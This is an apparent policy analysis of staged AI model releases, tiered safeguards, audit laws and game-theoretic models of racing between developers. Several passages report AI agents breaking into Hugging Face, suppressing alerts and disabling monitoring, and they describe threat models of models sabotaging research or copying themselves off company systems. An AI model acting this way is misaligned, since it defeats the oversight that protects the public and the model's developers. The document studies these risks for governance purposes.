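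Anthropic limited a product, which is the third grade on the scale of effects. It is harder to say whether it gave up a lead, because its own staff used the model while customers went without it. In a survey that Anthropic published with the announcement, technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimated that its overall progress less than doubled as a result, and METR suspects that even the staff's estimates were too high.

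Google took a similar approach in the autumn. On 2 September it launched the Fairwind Program. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes the programme as limited access for governments and trusted partners to Google's most advanced cyber defence tools. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists healthcare providers and telecommunications companies among the organisations the programme aims to reach early. Members were the first outside customers to get Gemini 4 Argon when Google announced it on 30 September. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, Google vets the organisations, restricts access to approved teams and forbids reselling or sharing that access.

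Google gave two reasons for starting with a small release, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). It said that a model this capable needed a phased release to be safe, and that it was still adjusting the safeguards with feedback from early testers. It planned to give the defenders and its own internal teams a version without restrictions on cyber tasks.

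The restricted stage lasted two weeks. On 13 October Google opened Argon to developers who pay for programming access and to subscribers of its Pro and Ultra plans, so two of the six steps happened on the same day. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers". Users of the free service still had to wait, as Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* pointed out.

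Google had a commercial reason to hurry. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reports that Argon matched the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a composite index, at 60% of the cost per task. Starting with paying customers also suited Google's business because they bring in money, though they may also be easier to identify and shut out if they misuse the model. To judge whether the two weeks improved safety, an outsider would need to know which safeguards Google changed in response to the first users' reports.

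### One model with two levels of safeguards

A company can also release a model to the public and to vetted customers at the same time, but with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is for general use and blocks certain tasks in biology, cybersecurity and other fields where the same knowledge can do good or harm. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these blocks for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. At launch, only certain organisations in the United States could get Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

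Anthropic says that a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens every conversation with Fable 5.1 to guard against hacking. Conversations that seem to concern cybersecurity go to a second AI model, which uses the probe's result to help decide whether to block them. On most of Anthropic's services, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers blocked requests instead. The filters reacted consistently on every cyber test Anthropic tried, so the company concludes that Fable 5.1 gives hackers no more help than Opus 4.8 would, and it publishes no separate cyber scores for Fable 5.1.

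These safeguards block some harmless work because Anthropic chose a wide safety margin, though less often than Fable 5's safeguards did at launch. They may also let something dangerous through. Anthropic says that bypassing them is extremely difficult but possible, and that it had found no evidence of a method serious enough for its "critical" rating.

Customers also bear some of the burden. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic keeps Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, even for businesses whose earlier agreements did not let it keep any. Stored traffic can help a company work out how an attack happened, but some customers will need legal advice before they accept the rule. The rerouting affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that it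 covered certain requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers.

Tiered safeguards cost a company much less than a delay. Anthropic can sell the model to everyone from the first day and lose only the sales that the filters block. A company may therefore adopt tiered safeguards more readily, but they are weaker evidence that it would give up sales for safety. The safeguards fail if users get past the filters or someone steals the weights, which are the same for both versions.

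The two tiers also overlap somewhat. Every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos 5.1 and scans the customer's software for flaws and proposes repairs. These customers get some of the model's abilities through a product with a fixed purpose, without direct access to the model.

### What a preview can find

Whether a small group of early users discovers a fault depends on how often the fault occurs and how many sessions they run. Suppose a fault occurs with probability p in each session, where a session is one conversation or task. The chance that n sessions all pass without the fault is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% sure of seeing the fault at least once, the company needs enough sessions to bring that chance down to 5%, which is about 3/p sessions when p is small.

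A fault that occurs once in 100,000 sessions takes about 300,000 sessions to find. If 1,000 testers each run ten sessions a day, they need 30 days. A million users working at the same rate need about 43 minutes.

| How often the fault occurs | Sessions needed for 95% confidence | 1,000 testers | 1 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 sessions | 3,000 | About 7 hours | 26 seconds |
| Once in 100,000 sessions | 300,000 | 30 days | 43 minutes |
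| Once in 10 million sessions | 30 million | More than 8 years | 3 days |

A preview of a few weeks is good at catching common faults but will miss most very rare ones. In two weeks, about the length of Argon's restricted stage, the same 1,000 testers would run 140,000 sessions and have a 75% chance of seeing the fault that occurs once in 100,000 sessions.

A fault that never appears in a small release can still affect many sessions in a larger one. If 300,000 sessions pass without the fault, the company can be 95% confident that it occurs less than once in 100,000 sessions. With a million users running ten sessions each per day, a fault only slightly rarer than that would still affect nearly 100 sessions daily. Whether this is acceptable depends on the fault, since deleting a database does far more harm than badly formatting a spreadsheet.

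The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- The fault is equally likely in every session, and early users do the same kinds of things as later ones.
- The sessions are independent. If one tester repeats the same task a hundred times, the company learns much less than it would from a hundred different tasks.
- Somebody notices the fault whenever it occurs. If monitoring catches only half the cases, the company needs twice as many sessions.
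- The model, its tools and its safeguards stay the same throughout the preview and afterwards.

Attackers deliberately break the first two assumptions. They search for the rare input that triggers a fault, often with software that tries thousands of variants, and can then reuse it and share it. A weakness that ordinary users would encounter once in 100,000 sessions may then appear in every session an attacker runs. An attacker who finds a weakness during the preview also has good reason to keep it secret until the model is on general sale. A company that vets its early customers tries to keep attackers out, so a month without reported problems among trusted defenders is weak evidence that the filters will work when anyone can subscribe.

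Outside testers who deliberately attack the model can fill part of this gap. The choice of early users matters too. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends auditing models during a staged release and letting a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Such a board could admit people whose uses the company had not considered, and reassure auditors who suspect they will lose access if they publish something unflattering. The developers of Mythos Preview and Argon chose the customers for those releases themselves. A group of security specialists will learn a lot about how a model finds software flaws, but very little about how it affects lonely teenagers, for example.

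### Risk before any release

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that companies and evaluators, including METR, focused too much on release. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, unlike a car, which can be crash-tested before sale because the danger begins when people drive it. METR instead compared such a model to a dangerous pathogen, which laboratories must keep secure long before anyone makes a product from it.

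METR described three ways this could happen. Thieves could steal the model's weights, or the research secrets needed to build a similar one. Employees could misuse the model, perhaps for ideological reasons, without anyone outside the company knowing it existed. The model itself could also pursue goals nobody intended, even during training, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers the company doesn't control.

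The three dangers also differ in how far a company can reverse them. It can take a model off sale, which ends misuse by customers, and stop its own staff and agents from using it. But stopping training doesn't remove the risk of theft, because someone can steal the weights as long as they exist. METR therefore considers training much harder to reverse than either kind of use.

METR still considers tests before release necessary because they can prevent a good deal of misuse by customers. It also wants companies to act earlier, by forecasting what a model will be able to do before they train it and testing it for dangerous abilities before large numbers of staff use it. METR says companies should also secure the weights, monitor internal use, protect whistleblowers and tell the public which rules they follow for models that are not on sale.

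Events in 2026 supported part of this argument. OpenAI was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face that summer, so choosing customers more carefully would not have prevented the break-in. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity tests. Its System Card for Mythos 5.1 meets some of METR's requests by reporting what the company's monitoring found during internal use. But Anthropic's main evidence that the model can't replace its researchers is their extensive use of it in daily work, and a company can gather such evidence only by accepting the risk that METR described.

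Anthropic's August risk report discusses two models that the company has no plans to release publicly. Neither vetted customers nor the public will use these models and find their faults, so outsiders depend on what Anthropic chooses to report and on any evaluators it gives access to.

A company could apply the same method to its internal use by giving a new model to a few employees with narrow permissions, letting outside evaluators examine it, and only then allowing it to work on more important systems. This might catch a model that misbehaves, and it would make misuse by staff harder. It would do little against theft, because the weights could be stolen from the first day of internal use. Only better security or delaying the model's training reduces that risk.

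## What laws and agreements require

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI companies, but no company has to hire an auditor until 2028. California and New York make the same companies publish safety policies and report serious incidents, but let them decide how much to involve outsiders. European officials can already order a model off the market. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would give the American government a similar power for emergencies. The White House Accord and the tests run by the American and British government institutes are voluntary for the companies.

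Most of these laws apply to developers based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train their models. The American threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the European one.

| Instrument | Who is covered | What must be examined, and by whom | Status and start | Can it stop a release? | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10^26 operations; audits only for those with revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the Act and the company's own policy, by a hired auditor, every year | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Only if the company has not registered | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
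| California SB 53 | Same thresholds | Catastrophic risks, by the company itself | In force since 1 January 2026 | No | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | Verification organisations, and companies that choose to use them | AI systems and models, by state-certified verifiers | Takes effect 1 January 2027; certification due by 1 January 2028 | No | None for companies that stay out |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Sets standards for auditors; orders no audit of frontier developers | Signed 9 September 2026 | No | None for AI developers |
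| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, by the company itself | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Not on safety grounds | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Systemic risks, by the provider; the Commission may run its own evaluation | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 | Yes | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
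| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Systemic risks, by independent external evaluators, with two exceptions | Published July 2025 | Signatories promise to hold back models with unacceptable risk | None of its own |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers by size | Compliance, by an auditor every year; for the largest, adequacy of safeguards, by a licensed verifier | Bill, in a House committee in September 2026 | Yes, for a limited time | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
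| White House Accord | Six signatory companies | Internal controls, with an external auditor | Signed 29 September 2026 | No | None |
| US and UK government testing | Companies that agree to it | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards, by government staff | In use since 2024 | No | None |

### The Illinois audit

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law's central section requires large developers to write, publish and follow a frontier safety policy, and an auditor checks whether they have done so.

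The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The Act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes, but does not mention interviews with staff or tests of a model, so it is unclear whether the auditor may conduct them. The auditor must still report in detail on the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over safety, which would be hard to judge from documents alone.

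Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe what it redacted and why. The state's attorney general can also request the report, but the Act entitles that office only to a version with the same kinds of redaction.

The weakest part of the scheme is the standard the auditor applies, which is whether the company has "substantially complied" with the Act and with its own policy. The policy must cover listed subjects, such as risk thresholds and the security of model weights, but the company decides how strict to be on each. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a company that set its risk thresholds very high and kept to them. The company may also relax its policy at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

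The Act turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. The policy must describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. If a company has written that it will not launch a model without certain safeguards, and then does, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty. The threat of a penalty may help hold a company to its word during a hurried launch, but it may also lead lawyers to write vaguer policies.

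From 2027, the Act bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois without filing a statement of its ownership and contact details. This is the only outright ban in the Act, and it has little to do with safety. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

### California and New York

DLA Piper (2026) found California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law very similar apart from Illinois's audit requirement. All three require developers to publish safety policies and transparency reports, and to send state officials risk assessments and reports of critical incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit. SB 53 does require large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, even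 if none did.

The states' attorneys general enforce these laws. Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois and New York laws expressly bar private lawsuits over violations. California's SB 53 has no such clause, and it lets employees sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

In September 2026 California added two laws about AI auditors. CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on the same day, which GovBuddy's copy of *SB 813* (2026) gives as 9 September. SB 813 creates a class of independent verification organisations that meet state requirements for expertise and method. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary, so no developer has to hire one. AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's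 analysis of an early version, *AB 1405* (2025), the minimum standards were to apply to audits carried out under state statutes. SB 53 does not require audits, so California has built up the supply of auditors for frontier AI without requiring developers to use them.

A supply of certified auditors could still matter, because a later law or a cautious insurer could require them. Certification might also settle questions about auditors' independence. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of free access to an OpenAI model, provided by OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The model belonged to the same family as the models that took part in the attack. METR needed a capable model to read the records, but outsiders can fairly ask whether an investigator should depend on the company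 under investigation for its main tool.

### The European rules

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. It does not require an outsider to do the testing. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the computing threshold, but it does not need a licence to start selling the model.

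Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a provider that refuses to give access or take these measures. These powers let the Commission reach the third grade on the scale of effects without the company's agreement, although probably after the launch.

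The requirement for outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risk, in addition to their own staff. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. This exception could prove important because there are so few qualified evaluators. A company that uses it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

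Signatories also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, so the company makes the first judgement. They agree to give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time it goes on sale. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and Meta declined. The Act still binds companies that don't sign, and they must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

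### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* identifies it as H.R. 9925. The bill would require large developers, defined as those with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years, to undergo an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. Auditors under the bill would have a clear right of access to staff and systems as well as documents, and the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the companies' policies.

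The bill's main new requirement applies to very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. They would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, covering internal use as well as products on sale. The organisation would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not press for milder wording before officials saw the findings. The government could also read the unredacted version.

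The bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Two competent verifiers could disagree widely about both the benefits and the risk, and a company that promised enormous benefits could argue for accepting a considerable risk.

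Under the bill, the company would have 14 days after each report to explain how it will respond to any recommended corrections. The verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is enough. Later regulations would determine when a company must make the corrections. But a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, sale or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The company could challenge the order at an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it.

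A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the company had failed to act. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, but the bill weakens that incentive by shielding licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on frontier developers for transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among the bill's targets. If Congress passed the bill before 2028, the Illinois audit might never begin, but the federal audit would replace it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 17 September and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. He thought it could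 join a larger AI package ready for a floor vote in December.

### The Accord and government testing

The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. A signatory that backed out would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's disapproval. OpenAI mentioned the Accord when it signed agreements with outside assessors in November, so the Accord may have influenced the company's conduct to some degree.

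Government testing is voluntary too. In August 2024, the US institute now called CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. CAISI and UK AISI can warn a company about what they find, but neither can block a release. Their influence depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with governments, which are also customers and possible regulators.

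Some American politicians want a compulsory scheme. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed one in 2025, which Biometric Update described in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers above a set computing threshold would have to submit their models to a programme in the Department of Energy before selling them. In September 2026, Representative Sam Liccardo said he had not yet seen a serious AI bill come to the floor, according to Saxena.

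### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without proper safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI ran the models in a flawed testing environment. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (AFP, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents.

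The complaint alleges that OpenAI's conduct was a public nuisance because it endangered the public, and that its assurances about safety misled the public, in breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), Bonta's office says OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The complaint also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations.

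Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that the order would require monitoring and secure test environments, and that he seeks $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents were one violation, the penalty would be $200,000. It could be much larger if a court counted each person misled as a violation, but the order and the loss of profits are the serious threats.

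OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. He said OpenAI had published its own technical report and an independent one, strengthened its safeguards and notified the affected organisations. He also said it had cooperated with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

The new AI laws don't fit this attack well. Under the Illinois Act, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, and SB 53 uses much the same definition. Without a death or injury, the attack would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require injury, so companies would have to report any loss of control within 72 hours.

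The suit could make companies more careful about what they promise, including under voluntary agreements such as the Accord. It could also make them publish less. Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's admission in October that its agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, so company lawyers may advise against similar admissions unless the law requires them.

### What a fine must outweigh

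The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days of sales. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, the maximum fine would be €1.095 billion.

To deter a company that considers only money, the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it must exceed the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a company can launch a model early by skipping a required evaluation. If the model raises sales by 20% and half the extra revenue is profit, each day gained is worth 10% of the company's daily sales before the launch.

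- If the company launches 30 days early, it gains three days' turnover. The maximum fine deters it only if the chance of paying is above 27%.
- If it launches 90 days early, it gains nine days' turnover, and the chance must be above 82%.
- If it launches 110 days early, it gains eleven days' turnover, and even a certain fine is too small.

Real gains could be larger, because customers who would have gone to a rival may stay for years and investors may pay more for a company that leads. The Commission may also set a fine well below the ceiling, which it calculates from turnover in the previous financial year. If a company's turnover has tripled since then, the maximum fine is less than four days of its current turnover.

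An order to withdraw the model could cost the company more than a fine. If the company earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU and the order stops all of those sales, it loses more revenue in 55 days than the largest possible fine. The loss grows until the company complies, whereas a fine is a fixed sum it can set aside.

The American state fines are far smaller by comparison. A company with revenue of $36.5 billion a year takes in $1 million in about 14 minutes and $3 million in about 43 minutes. An AAL-2 audit would probably cost at least $1 million, so a company that skipped its first Illinois audit might pay no more in fines than it saved. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary fine of $1 million a day would equal 1% of that company's revenue for as long as a single breach lasted. The daily fine for defying an emergency order would be up to 10% of revenue, and a willful violation would be a crime.

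## What theory predicts about audits and delay under competition

A company deciding whether to launch early has to consider its rivals as well as any fine for doing so. If the rivals are about to launch anyway, waiting may lose the company customers without making anyone safer. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, can show when companies in this position will hold back. The results depend heavily on the assumptions, but they help identify what an audit or an agreed delay would have to change.

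### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

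A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ determines how much skill matters. When μ is low, the teams are so close in ability that a little extra risk can win the race.

The paper then derives the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, there are n teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the change makes a disaster more likely by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en).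 If μ/(en) is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety.

With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. The table gives the results of the paper's formulas for this case and three others.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of skill (μ) | Disaster risk if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
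| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous, and so does greater enmity between teams. Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities also adds to the danger. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of enmity. A narrow lead therefore leaves little room for safety. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it finds it is weak.

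An audit report that tells rivals how capable an unreleased model is could make them cut corners, so auditors have a reason to limit what they publish about capabilities while writing freely about safeguards. The percentages are a poor guide to real companies because this race has one finish line and only the winner can cause a disaster. AI companies release model after model, and a company in third place can also do a lot of damage.

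### When companies can hold back together

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked how companies might escape such a race. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, and Brundage later led the proposal for frontier AI audits. They accept that a race to the bottom can happen, in which one company spends less on safety to get ahead, the others follow, and all end up in roughly the same competitive position but with riskier products.

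Drug companies, like AI companies, gain from being first, but they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulators, courts and customers hold drug companies responsible for more of the harm they cause. Since a later company can build on the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, Askell and colleagues also doubt that the first company always wins. If being first brings little advantage, companies have less reason to hurry.

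In theory, companies cooperate more easily when they trust one another, gain a lot if all are careful, and lose a lot if all are careless. It also helps if a company loses little by being careful alone and gains little by taking advantage of a careful rival. A game with two companies shows how these conditions work together. Each company can release its model now or wait until it has finished its safety work. The table gives one company's payoffs in arbitrary units, and its rival faces the same payoffs.

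| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 8 | 2 |
| Company releases now | 10 | 5 |

Each company would get 8 if both waited, instead of the 5 it gets if both release. But if its rival waits, a company gets 10 by releasing instead of 8, and if its rival releases, it gets 5 by releasing instead of 2. Releasing now is better either way, so both release and get 5.

Now suppose that a company that releases early faces an expected penalty x, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. If the rival waits, the company gets 10 − x by releasing and 8 by waiting, so waiting is better when x is above 2. Joint waiting is then stable, because neither company gains by releasing early. If the rival releases, the company gets 5 − x by releasing and 2 by waiting, so waiting is better when x is above 3. Waiting is therefore best whatever the rival does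 when x is above 3. The two thresholds correspond to two of the five conditions, since 2 is the gain from exploiting a careful rival and 3 is the loss from being careful alone.

When the penalty x is between 2 and 3, a company should wait only if it is confident enough that its rival will. If it thinks the rival will wait with probability p, waiting is worth 2 + 6p on average and releasing is worth 5 + 5p − x, so waiting is better when p is greater than 3 − x. That means p must be above 10% at a penalty of 2.9, above 50% at 2.5, and above 90% at 2.1.

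Audits can help in both ways. Suppose the penalty is 5 but a company that breaks the agreement has only a 30% chance of incurring it. The expected penalty is 1.5, and both companies will release. If auditors raise that chance to 50%, the expected penalty becomes 2.5, and joint waiting becomes possible. Auditors can then also confirm to each company that the other is keeping the agreement, which raises p.

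If the penalty x is below 2, that confirmation achieves nothing, because a company that knows its rival will wait still does better by releasing. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises this objection to Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. He argues that bank supervisors have an effect because serious government penalties back them up. The state fines that American AI companies face are too small to do the same.

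A reward for waiting would work as well as a penalty of the same size. Amodei believes Anthropic has found such a reward in recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may well work for practices that cost little, but it is less likely to make up for the sales a company loses by holding back its best model.

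The companies may also hold back because they will face the same choice with every new model. If one breach leads both to release early from then on, the company that breached first gains 2 once and loses 3 in every later round. It therefore does better by waiting if it values each round at least 40% as much as the one before. This also requires verification, because each company must be able to detect a breach. The incentive to wait disappears if a company expects the next model to decide the whole race, and Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could have that effect.

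Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states choosing whether to race towards superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all valuable work. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allowed for a disaster much worse than losing the race. Both states race if they fear disaster little and pause if they fear it greatly. In between, there can be a "Trust" game, in which each state would pause if it were sure the other would too, much as the companies would with a penalty between 2 and 3. Two of the paper's authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

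### What buyers cannot see

Customers help set the payoffs in the game. They can see which model came out first and which one refuses more of their requests, but they can't see how likely each model is to cause serious harm. Askell and colleagues expect even the developers to have trouble measuring this risk. If customers choose by what they can see, they may reward the less careful company.

Economists call this problem adverse selection. Suppose buyers would pay $100 for a carefully tested AI service and $60 for a careless one, and the two cost $80 and $50 to provide. If buyers can tell them apart, the careful company makes $20 per customer and the careless one $10. If they can't, and half the companies are careful, buyers will pay about $80 for either. The careful company then makes nothing and the careless one makes $30. Careful companies test less carefully or leave the market, and once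 buyers realise this, they pay only $60.

An audit can reverse this. If it costs $5 per customer and only careful companies pass, they can charge $100 again and make $15. But a lenient auditor hurts careful companies as well as the public. Suppose all the careless companies apply and the auditor passes half of them. Then a third of certified companies are careless, buyers will pay only about $87, and a careful company makes less than $2 per customer. If more than 60% of careless companies pass, careful companies lose money on every customer.

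Even a strict audit influences buyers only as far as they care about the harm it measures. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the people inside. Similarly, a bank that buys an AI model to write software loses nothing when a criminal uses the same model to attack a hospital. The bank may understand the audit and still choose the cheaper or faster product. To protect the hospital, a court or regulator would have to use the audit's findings against the developer.

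### Who chooses and pays the auditor

When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor can become lenient even without a bribe, because it knows it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. The Illinois law bans fees that depend on the result, but it doesn't stop a company from hiring a more lenient auditor next time.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite the case of Enron, an American company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie see similar risks in AI, where an assessor may depend on one company for most of its work, own shares in it or hope for a job there.

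Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund. Each leading AI company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, rotate them after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference. The money should be enough, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit costs $1 million or more. But if contributions are voluntary, a company can stop paying after a bad report. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, to start the fund, which could give the companies influence over its rules. A compulsory levy and an independent board would largely address these problems.

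Random assignment takes the choice of auditor away from the company, even if the company still pays. The auditor then has less reason to please the company, because its verdict can't win or lose it the client. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat combined random assignment with payment from a central pool. Random assignment is difficult in frontier AI because there are so few auditors. After those with conflicts of interest or the wrong expertise are excluded, only two or three may be left to draw from.

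Insurers have a better reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Germany's TÜV inspection bodies began with an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers, after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. An insurer of AI companies could charge less to those that pass a strict audit. But boilers exploded one at a time, often enough for insurers to learn from the accidents, while an AI catastrophe could strike many customers at once and cost more than any insurer can pay. Developers also have little reason to insure against harm that the law doesn't make them pay for. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require frontier companies that sell to them to carry explicit cover.

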